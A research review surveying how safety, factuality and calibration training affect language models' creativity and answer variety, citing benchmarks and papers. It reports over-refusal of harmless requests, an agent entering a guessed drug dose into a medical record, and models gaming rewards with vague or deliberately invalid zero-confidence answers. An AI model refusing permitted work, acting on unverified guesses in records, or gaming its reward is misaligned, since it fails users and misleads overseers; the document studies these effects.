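Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when someone asks how to kill a process that has frozen a computer. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, combines requests like this with ones a model should refuse. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only reward models had learned to prefer refusals almost regardless of the request. They correctly favoured refusal for 98.7% of the harmful requests, but correctly favoured an answer for only 5.8% of the harmless ones.

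That is an extreme case, and training on mixed data can avoid it, as it mostly did for Janiak and colleagues' models. The rate of over-refusal also depends on which questions researchers count as harmful. Huang and colleagues use "what is the f word in spanish?" as an example of a harmful question, though a slang dictionary would answer it.

How often a model refuses borderline requests is weak evidence about how original its other answers are. A filter in front of a model could block half of all requests without changing the model's answers to the rest. Variety can also fall without over-refusal, as it did under most of the methods that Janiak and colleagues tested.

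The two could still be connected, because a network uses the same parameters for every request. In Che and colleagues' trivia experiment, reluctance to answer spread from hard questions to easy ones, but the model retained the knowledge behind the answers. Over-refusal might spread in the same way without affecting the poems a model does write.

Over-refusal directly reduces originality when the original work involves borderline content, such as a plausible poisoning in a crime novel or a satirical speech for a repellent politician.

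### Safety and helpfulness in agents

People now often ask models to take actions, which can cause harm even when the request is legitimate. Plaut (2026) studied this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools such as a medical records system. An evaluator model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut trained four open models with DPO to improve safety alone, helpfulness alone, both in sequence, or both together.

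In one test case, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the record, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose, and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

Across all the training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. A linear fit explained 77% of the variation, and training for both at once produced a result near the same line. But the trade-off is not inevitable. One evaluator gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, compared with 2.69 and 1.74 for Phi 4, the most helpful of Plaut's four starting models. An agent can also get full marks on both scores in ToolEmu by looking up the missing information before acting. Plaut suggests that DPO or a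 shortage of suitable training pairs may explain why no trained model learned to do this consistently.

The order of training also mattered. About 84% of the safety gains remained after later helpfulness training, but only 4–11% of the helpfulness gains remained after later safety training. If safety training also reduced variety, later helpfulness training might not restore it. Plaut did not test variety and did not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

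In the metformin case, the safer agent gave up a guess that it had no good reason to believe. Such guessing is a kind of exploration, but few people would want it from software with access to their prescriptions. We can't infer much from this result about an agent that proposes unlikely ideas for someone else to check, since a proposal changes nothing in the patient's record.

### Developers' rules on creative latitude

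OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they don't want their models to be generally timid. Their documents are evidence of what the companies intend, not of how models behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new Spec's five values is honesty, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about uncertainty. Such a rule forbids presenting a guess as knowledge but allows speculation that the model labels as speculation.

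OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* said of an earlier version of the Model Spec that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts line by line and judges them philosophically and practically similar, so the written spec probably allows about as much creative freedom as before.

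Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and generally prefer judgement to fixed rules. They expect no basic conflict between safety and helpfulness in most everyday tasks, including writing. By that standard, a model would fail if it refused to voice a fictional villain merely because villains are wicked.

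OpenAI and Anthropic also have reasons for caution besides preventing harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational damage among its goals, and Anthropic's constitution allows for guidelines that reflect reputational factors. A lurid monologue or a tasteless joke may embarrass the company even if it hurts nobody. Rewarding models for avoiding such embarrassment could discourage strange but harmless writing, and a study might count this as an effect of safety training.

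Some evidence suggests that harmlessness training may not affect unrelated writing. Plaut started with four models that their developers had already trained for safety, yet all four scored poorly for safety on ToolEmu. Plaut suggests that such training may not carry over to complex tasks with tools. If safety training changes only how models respond to dangerous requests, it can't explain why they repeatedly open poems about coffee with a rich aroma.

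Askell and Carlsmith describe the opposite risk. In their experience, training a model in even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person. A model trained on this rule might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The two observations are compatible, because a model can fail to generalise the lesson its developer intended and still generalise an unintended one widely. For example, it might learn to refuse only the dangerous requests that resemble its training examples, while its responses to all other requests become blander.

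## Interventions that make models more factual

Accuracy training could unintentionally make a model's stories blander if the network uses the same parts to invent story details and to make up facts. This is plausible. A model names a lighthouse keeper in a story by choosing something that fits the surrounding text, and it may do the same in a biography when it hasn't stored the subject's birthplace.

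Creative output and factual errors often rise and fall together, but this can't show that they have a common source. Mohsin and colleagues note that raising the temperature increases both. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the right year for a battle and 10% to a wrong one, and in a story assigns 90% to one plot turn and 10% to another. Doubling the temperature changes each pair to 75% and 25%, so the model makes more errors and writes more varied stories. This would happen even if facts and plots came from separate parts of the network, because temperature only changes the final probabilities. To learn whether they depend on the same parts, researchers have to change something inside the model and measure the effect on both.

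Most researchers who have studied the question intervened on models that were already trained. They changed how the model samples, what text it receives before answering, or which of its components are active. Their results describe how a trained network is organised. Further training can change that organisation, so it might reduce errors without the side effects of these interventions, or with different ones.

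### Less randomness late in a sentence

Early work changed only the sampling. A standard method, top-p sampling, draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Their example is "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", which can't become false until after the word "is". Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks p as the sentence goes on:

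p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the decay rate and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the value falls to 0.59 by the fifth token, reaches the floor at the twelfth and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

Lee and colleagues tested factual-nucleus sampling on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They measured errors by the share of names and other entities missing from the relevant Wikipedia article, and diversity by the share of distinct four-word sequences. Ordinary top-p sampling gave an error rate of 52.4% and a diversity of 0.88. Always choosing the most likely token lowered the error rate to 39.9%, but diversity fell to 0.05 because the model kept repeating itself. Factual-nucleus sampling gave 42.1% and 0.55. It also made fewer errors than top-p sampling with a lower p at the same level of diversity, so the error rate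 doesn't depend on diversity alone. But the method reduces randomness late in every sentence, in fairy tales as well as biographies.

### Three methods with different effects

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected that reducing hallucination would also reduce creativity. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, they tested three methods for reducing hallucination on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

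In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers them, and uses the results to write a final version.

Decoding by contrasting layers (DoLa) compares the next-token predictions that can be read from different layers of a model. At each step, it finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's and subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's. For example, an earlier layer might give Canberra 5% and Sydney 40% as the capital of Australia, and the last layer might give them 50% and 40%. After the subtraction, Canberra is ten times as likely as Sydney, because its probability grew tenfold between the two layers and Sydney's did not change.

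In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program adds relevant documents to the prompt. Here it added the three best-matching passages from a library of programming tutorials, documentation and code.

The researchers used two benchmarks. NeoCoder has 199 competition programming problems and bans up to five programming techniques, adding one ban at a time. Its divergent score is the share of techniques in a model's program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. This measures novelty only crudely, because the program doesn't have to work. CS4 asks a model to revise a given story to meet up to 39 requirements. Its divergent score multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences, so it measures variety of wording. The table shows the approximate range of changes in these scores, relative to the same model without the method.

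| Method | NeoCoder | CS4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

The largest gain and the largest loss both came from the smallest model, Llama 1B. Most other changes, averaged over three runs, were only a few percent. Separate scores for working programs and coherent stories barely changed under any method.

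The opposite effects count against the idea that whatever reduces hallucination also reduces creativity. But Banerjee and colleagues report only creativity scores, not whether the methods made these models hallucinate less, so readers cannot calculate from their results how much creativity a model loses for a given gain in accuracy. Chain of verification also lets a model rewrite its first draft, and rewriting alone might introduce unusual techniques. Retrieval may have had little effect because the passages, which came from a library of tutorials, were a poor match for programming problems framed as short stories.

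The researchers suggest a mechanism for DoLa's effect. They trained simple classifiers to predict from each layer's activity whether a program would get a high divergent score, and the early layers, which DoLa subtracts, tended to predict it best. When the researchers amplified the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent scores rose in Llama and Qwen, and the scores for working programs did not fall. This suggests that, at least in programming, a model can become more novel without becoming less correct. It doesn't show whether the altered models would get more trivia questions wrong.

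### Switching off components linked to creativity

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, tested the idea of shared mechanisms more directly in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They divided each network into attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and quarters of the blocks that process each token separately. They switched off one component at a time by fixing its output at its average value, then measured how far two creativity scores fell. The first score, called surprise, is the average distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences of a very short story, and the second is GPT-4's rating of stories from CS4. The ten components that most affected these scores formed the creativity-linked set.

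Next, the researchers switched off some of the creativity-linked components while the models answered 2,000 questions from each of two trivia-style tests, and did the same with 200 randomly chosen components. Switching off several of the creativity-linked components raised accuracy much more than switching off the random ones did. For example, Llama first answered that the opera singer born Helen Mitchell was Emma Calvé, but with one attention head switched off, it correctly answered Nellie Melba. The models' general fluency and the length of their answers barely changed, so neither explains the gains.

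Glazer and colleagues report results only for those of the ten components whose gains stood out from the random components, so the average effect of all ten is unknown. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because they picked the ten for their large effects on stories, and most random components probably do little. A better control would be components with equally large effects on another feature of stories, such as mood.

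The corrected answers also raise doubts about whether the original errors were inventions. Many were mix-ups between real things, such as naming Bette Davis instead of Joan Crawford, or Italy instead of Germany as the host of the 2006 World Cup. Others came from misjudging what kind of answer was needed. When asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, Qwen first answered "clothing", which is true, and after the change answered "skirt", the expected answer. The scoring counts all of these as hallucinations.

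### Steering towards and away from creativity

In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues represented creativity as a direction in a model's activity, which at any layer is a long list of numbers. To find the direction, they averaged these lists over stories written under instructions to be unconventional and subtracted the average for plain stories that used the same cue words. They then added multiples of the difference to the model's activity as it ran. Adding a negative multiple pushes the model away from creative writing.

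| Multiple | Llama, trivia accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, trivia accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Pushing the models away from creativity lowered surprise by about a quarter and raised accuracy by four or five points. This is the more convincing half of the result, because merely disturbing a model would be unlikely to improve its answers. Pushing towards creativity lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points and raised its surprise by 5%, though at +1 its surprise was slightly below normal. A strong push in any direction might lower accuracy, so a random direction would have been a useful comparison. The creativity direction also affected tasks other than stories, raising Llama's score on the Alternative Uses Test from 19.3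 to 28.6 and Qwen's score on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for words as unrelated in meaning as possible, from 68.1 to 73.7.

The researchers built a hallucination direction in the same way, from wrong and right trivia answers, and compared it with the creativity direction. The cosine of the angle between them, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they compared the creativity direction with one that separates positive from negative film reviews, and got a cosine of −0.46 in Qwen and −0.07 in Llama.

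The two directions clearly overlap, but the cosine doesn't show what they have in common. It might be uncertainty, since a model's next-word predictions are probably less certain both when it gets a trivia question wrong and when it has to avoid the obvious story. The Qwen control is also a reason for caution, because −0.46 is sizeable for two properties that should be mostly unrelated.

The overlap is only partial. At a cosine of 0.74, about 55% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, and 45% is perpendicular to it. In Llama the split is 48% and 52%. Steering with only the perpendicular part would test whether creativity can rise without a loss of accuracy, but the paper does not report that experiment.

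### Whether the trade-off is structural

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a structural property of how these models represent and generate text. They also warn that targeting components linked to creativity to reduce hallucination will make the models somewhat less creative. Their data support the warning fairly well, but the broader conclusion goes too far. They studied two models of similar size and measured factual accuracy with short trivia answers, which they acknowledge may not represent larger models or longer writing. Surprise is also a weak measure of creativity, because a story can score well by changing the subject, even if the change makes no sense.

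They also suggest that new training objectives could separate creative from factual processing. If that worked, the trade-off would come from how developers trained these models and would not be inherent to language models.

Hallucination may instead share a mechanism with over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied neurons, the individual units of a network, in six models. Using fewer than one in a thousand neurons, they could tell wrong TriviaQA answers from right ones 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% using the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues infer that these neurons promote over-compliance. If they are right,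 a developer could reduce hallucination by making a model more willing to object, which wouldn't obviously make its fiction worse. Testing the models' stories while suppressing these neurons would help show whether hallucination shares a mechanism with over-compliance or with creativity.

### Editing weights for originality

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) made models more original, rather than more factual, and then checked their knowledge. Their method runs a model on contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and scores each weight (one of the numbers that training adjusts) by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals reaching it. It then strengthens the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others.

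Across six models, the edit raised scores on the Divergent Association Task by up to 14 percentile points on a human scale. It also made the models less repetitive: each model's ten most frequent words made up an average of 25.5% of its answers before the edit, and about 10 percentage points less afterward. People rated the edited models' unusual uses for objects as more original and surprising, but less useful. One highly rated suggestion was to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba.

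Schapiro and colleagues measured factual accuracy with 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.13 points. They then tried to protect the models' knowledge by not editing any weight that also ranked highly on MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of edited weights, but accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points, and the gain in divergent thinking grew slightly.

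The researchers interpret this as evidence that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are inseparable in the weights. But if the scoring method had found the weights that MMLU depends on, leaving them alone should have helped. The method may therefore be faulty, a possibility they acknowledge. MMLU is also multiple choice, so a model can lose points without inventing anything, and the test can't show whether the edited models hallucinate more in free text.

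*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trains models to make creative associations, also cautions that diversity can reduce precision. *CREATE* (2026), a test of associative creativity, reports a similar trade-off with factuality.

### Training for factuality

Few researchers have trained a model to be factual and then measured its variety or creativity. Lee and colleagues did so in the same 2022 study as their sampling method. They continued training base models on Wikipedia, adding the article's title to each sentence and training only on the second half of the sentence, where a wrong word is more likely to make it false. In a model with 530 billion parameters, this reduced unsupported names from 33.3% to 18.3%, but diversity fell from 0.90 to 0.68. The sampling settings were unchanged, so the drop came from the model itself. Greater accuracy may not fully explain such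 drops, because training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on ordinary Wikipedia text lowered diversity from 0.88 to 0.85 without reducing its errors. Training on encyclopedic prose therefore seems to reduce variety slightly even when accuracy doesn't improve.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. A program compared each answer with web pages on the subject and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. After training, the model made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in wrong claims. The model's AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 54.7 to 53.9. A different reward, based on the share of claims that a program could verify, lowered that score to 42.2, partly because the model learned to write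 vague, trivially true statements.

Under the all-or-nothing reward, "I don't know" scores the same as a correct answer. Answering can therefore never raise the score, and a model that maximised reward alone would answer only when certain. The KL penalty counters this tendency to abstain by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, but when the researchers required a guess, it was as accurate as before training. Users could therefore still get its doubtful answers, but they would have to ask for them. Chen and colleagues tested general skills but not creative writing. They also stopped training if any skill fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the side effects were small.

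*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this report's question directly. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B with different rewards and scored each copy's creative writing. One reward measured whether an answer kept to its source text, and another measured writing quality. Their own method, also called HARPO, uses both rewards but counts the one for writing only when the reward model detects no hallucination.

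| Reward | Summaries with hallucinations | Creative writing score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training for faithfulness alone reduced the creative writing score by 43%, but it reduced the general score by 53%, so the decline was not specific to creative work. The model's summaries became shorter and more cautious, and similar changes in its other responses could lower its scores on any open-ended task. Both scores are based on a judge model's preferences, so they don't measure whether the stories became less original or more alike.

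HARPO's results suggest that developers can avoid this loss. In all five models that Yu and colleagues tested, the method lowered hallucination rates and raised both writing and general scores above the starting model's. The evidence is preliminary, because each result comes from a single run and the reward model used in training also judged the hallucinations. HARPO begins with mostly creative prompts and ends with mostly factual ones. Reversing this order raised the creative writing score to 34.30, but 9.64% of summaries contained hallucinations, a higher rate than the starting model's.

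## Training for calibrated confidence and varied answers together

HARPO improved a model's factuality and its writing by combining two rewards. Other researchers have similarly combined correctness with calibrated confidence, or quality with variety. Most pursued only one of these pairs, so the evidence that one model can be calibrated, accurate and varied comes from only a few experiments.

### Rewarding correctness and honest confidence

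Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the usual correctness reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), trains a model to reason about a question, answer it, discuss what might be wrong with the answer and state a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

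If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That average is then p², which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right still gets the highest average reward. The Brier penalty therefore gives the model no reason to choose a worse answer.

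Some other ways of scoring confidence do give it a reason. The Brier penalty is never more than 1, the reward for a right answer. The logarithmic score, another standard choice, deducts −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its penalty has no upper limit. The table shows the average reward for an answer under four schemes, assuming the model states its confidence honestly where the scheme asks for it.

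| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Wrong answers cost 1 | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.0025 | −0.15 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns exactly 0. A genuine answer does better only if it is more than about 65% likely to be right, so this reward discourages long shots about as strongly as a penalty of λ = 2 does. Under RLCR, a long shot always earns slightly more than 0.

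Damani and colleagues used a toy task to confirm that training with the logarithmic score can lead a model to give answers that are certain to be wrong. The model sees up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and predicts the next draw, but it can instead give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer nearly every time, which left it with zero accuracy and perfect calibration. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. This failure did not occur on trivia questions, where training with the logarithmic score gave only slightly worse results than training with the Brier score.

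Rewarding calibration alone can also make a model's answers useless. An RLVR model trained further with only the Brier score as its reward learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. The researchers avoided this by applying the Brier reward only to the tokens where the model discussed and stated its confidence. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0%, and ECE was 0.08. This version may be better for exploration because the calibration reward no longer directly affects which answer the model chooses.

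### What RLCR does to accuracy and exploration

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often justified. The table also includes an RLVR model whose confidence comes from a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answer is correct.

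| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model claimed near-certainty almost every time, so its ECE was the difference between 100% and its accuracy. RLCR brought ECE close to zero and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Similar training on maths left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7%, against 72.9% for RLVR) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar tests, RLCR's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

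Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its doubts. Having the RLVR model write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still reached 0.09 without the analysis.

RLCR gives a model no reason to abstain, but it doesn't reward exploration when a likelier answer is available. For two answers with chances p₁ and p₂ of being right, the gap in average reward is p₁² − p₂², which is the gap under a correctness reward alone multiplied by p₁ + p₂. If only one of them can be right, that sum is at most 1, so RLCR never widens the gap. For chances of 60% and 5%, the gap falls from 0.55 to 0.36. By the KL formula with β = 0.05, training would multiply the odds in favour of the first answer by about 1,300 instead of 60,000, which is still enough to make the second very rare. Damani and colleagues used no KL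 penalty, so nothing in their objective keeps the second answer from disappearing.

The RLCR paper did not measure how varied the model's answers were. It found that a vote among several answers was more accurate when each was weighted by its stated confidence than when all counted equally. Calibrated confidence can therefore help to select a good answer, but only after the model has produced several.

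### Rewarding a set of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give several different answers in one response, each with a confidence level. In their example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model suggests tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers in the set minus the answers' average Brier score. A separate format reward encourages the model to make the answers distinct.

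This gives the model a reason to include unlikely answers. In a set of three, an answer with probability p of being right adds 2p/3 + p²/3 to the average reward if the model reports its confidence honestly. A third answer with a 5% chance of being right adds about 0.034 without displacing the likeliest answer. The model still gets the highest average reward by choosing the three likeliest answers, so the reward encourages it to explore only as far down its own ranking as the size of the set allows.

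The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can be correct for the same symptoms. They sampled three separate responses from each single-answer model for comparison. In the table, diversity is the share of the three answers that are distinct. A correct diagnosis that is repeated appears to count only once.

| Training | Diversity | Correct diagnoses per set | First answer right |
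|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer RLVR | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Single-answer RLCR | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Single-answer RLVR, asked for three answers | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Multi-answer RLVR | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Multi-answer RLCR | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Single-answer RLCR produced less varied answers than plain RLVR here. This may be because several diagnoses can be right at once. The probabilities of two answers can then add up to more than 1, in which case RLCR favours the likelier one more strongly than a reward for correctness alone does. But the evidence that RLCR narrows answers is weak, since its answers were slightly more varied than RLVR's on HotpotQA (0.62 against 0.59) and on MBPP programming problems (2.13 distinct programs out of three, against 2.09).

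The multi-answer models' perfect diversity score is partly a product of the format reward, which favors distinct answers. A simple request for three answers scored 0.99, so a list prompt recovered variety without retraining, as with Verbalized Sampling. The benefit of multi-answer training is that more of the varied answers were correct. In a separate comparison of 30 answers from each kind of RLVR model, the multi-answer version produced about eight different diagnoses per case, compared with about four for the single-answer version, and found more of the correct diagnoses.

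However, the first answer was right less often with multi-answer RLCR (43% of cases) than with single-answer RLCR (55%). A doctor who wants a list of conditions to rule out would probably accept that, but a patient who reads only the first answer might not. On HotpotQA, the first answer was right 19% of the time with multi-answer RLCR and 17% with single-answer RLCR.

On MBPP, the first program was correct 48% of the time after multi-answer RLCR, against 27% for the single-answer version. This comparison may overstate the method's benefit because the single-answer version was a weak baseline: the untrained model solved 37% of the problems when asked for several programs. The count of distinct programs also overstates their variety, because it treats any difference in syntax as a new solution. In the paper's example of a varied set, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and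 compare their lengths, differing only in which intermediate step they store.

Puri and colleagues also measured calibration for the whole set of answers. When several diagnoses can be right, they treat the answers as independent to calculate the model's implied chance that at least one is right. For the patient above, that chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 71%. On DDXPlus, the calibration error for sets was 0.02 with multi-answer RLCR and 0.13 with multi-answer RLVR. The first answer's error was 0.01, about the same as for single-answer RLCR, so training for several answers did not damage calibration on this task.

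On HotpotQA, multi-answer RLCR had a set-level calibration error of 0.44, only slightly better than multi-answer RLVR's 0.47. For the first answer, its error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as though one of the answers had to be right, even though fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer. Reinforcement learning did not correct this tendency. A model that can't indicate that all three of its ideas are probably wrong is poorly suited to open research problems, where they usually are.

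### Training a model to sample at random

RLCR calibrates a model's stated confidence in its answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* addresses sampling calibration, which concerns how often the model gives each answer. The training set contains 1,988 requests covering 24 kinds of distribution. Each is for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread.

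The method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, has two versions. The hard-target version trains the model on numbers drawn from the distribution. The soft-target version calculates the correct probability of every possible next token and trains the model to match it. For example, if the valid outputs are 12, 17 and 20, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Calibration Fine-Tuning takes little compute, unlike the entropy adjustment that Cao and colleagues proposed, and the soft-target version needs only 189 updates.

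The researchers trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. On 12 kinds of distribution absent from training, both versions typically reduced the sampling error by a factor of two to four. The improvement also carried over to requests such as naming a random city or animal. In 100 attempts at each request, Qwen3-14B's share of distinct outputs rose from 10.9% to 49.1% with soft targets. But the share fell from 52.5% to 17.7% for the smallest Llama model, which was initially one of the most varied.

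The utility score used on NoveltyBench counts only the first answer in each group of equivalent answers and weights it by quality. Both versions raised this score for eight of the 12 models. The clearest failure was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. After soft-target training, it gave more distinct answers but its utility fell from 3.79 to 2.18, so much of the added variety was of little use.

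Performance fell most in arithmetic, with substantially lower scores on a 100-question version of GSM8K, while average scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense rose slightly. The paper suggests that the models learned to answer briefly, because every training example was a number with no reasoning. If so, the format of the examples caused the drop, not the improvement in sampling. A control model trained on equally short but non-random answers would help to separate these two explanations. The study did not test whether the models' stated confidence became more accurate.

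### Changing the penalty on preference training

The KL formula suggests another way to preserve variety. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that a KL penalty has two effects. It discourages answers that the reference model considers unlikely, and it encourages the model to spread its probability over many answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the first effect a weight of β and the second a separate weight of α. The optimum becomes

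π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(R(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the ordinary formula. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and 80% of raters prefer the first. Ordinary preference training with β = 0.1 raises the four-to-one preference to the tenth power, so the model produces the first answer about a million times as often as the second. With α = 1, the model would produce the first answer only four times as often as the second.

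Raising α also reduces an existing skew, which equal rewards alone can't do. With α twice β, three equally good cat names with starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would move to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. But raising α flattens all the probabilities, so sentences that make no sense also become more likely. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined when α was too high, so they used values well below the level needed to match raters' preferences exactly.

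They trained Mistral-7B on a public set of preference judgements and report more variety for a given loss of quality than they could get by raising the temperature of a DPO model. The same change to preference training also produced more correct answers to difficult maths problems over repeated attempts and better-calibrated option probabilities on multiple-choice tests.

According to the theory behind the method, however, a model trained at α = 1 with a neutral reference model gives each answer a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it, not the chance that it is true. If 80% of raters believed a falsehood, a model calibrated to their preferences would repeat it 80% of the time. Raters also disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training data, and some of that disagreement comes from mistakes that there is no benefit in the model reproducing.

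### Choosing rare answers as the good examples

Other methods keep the usual training algorithm and change which answers it rewards. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores their quality with a reward model. DivPO uses the rarest answer near the top as the good example and the most common answer near the bottom as the bad one, whereas ordinary DPO would typically pair the best answer with the worst. A threshold sets how far from the top or bottom an answer can be.

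Llama 3.1 8B chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time when asked to invent a person. The researchers measured variety as the number of different names, cities and occupations, divided by the number of validly formatted answers. The average was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after online DPO and 54.1% after online DivPO. On everyday requests, the best DivPO setting produced 46% more distinct words than DPO, and a judge model rated its answers slightly higher.

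Later comparisons were less favourable to DivPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's NoveltyBench score from 5.28 distinct answers to 4.34, although ordinary GRPO lowered it to 2.08. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) tested DivPO on three models and found changes of 0%, −6% and −4%. Both groups used their own versions of the method, which may have been less well tuned than the original. The original study also mostly counted words, whereas NoveltyBench counts functionally different answers.

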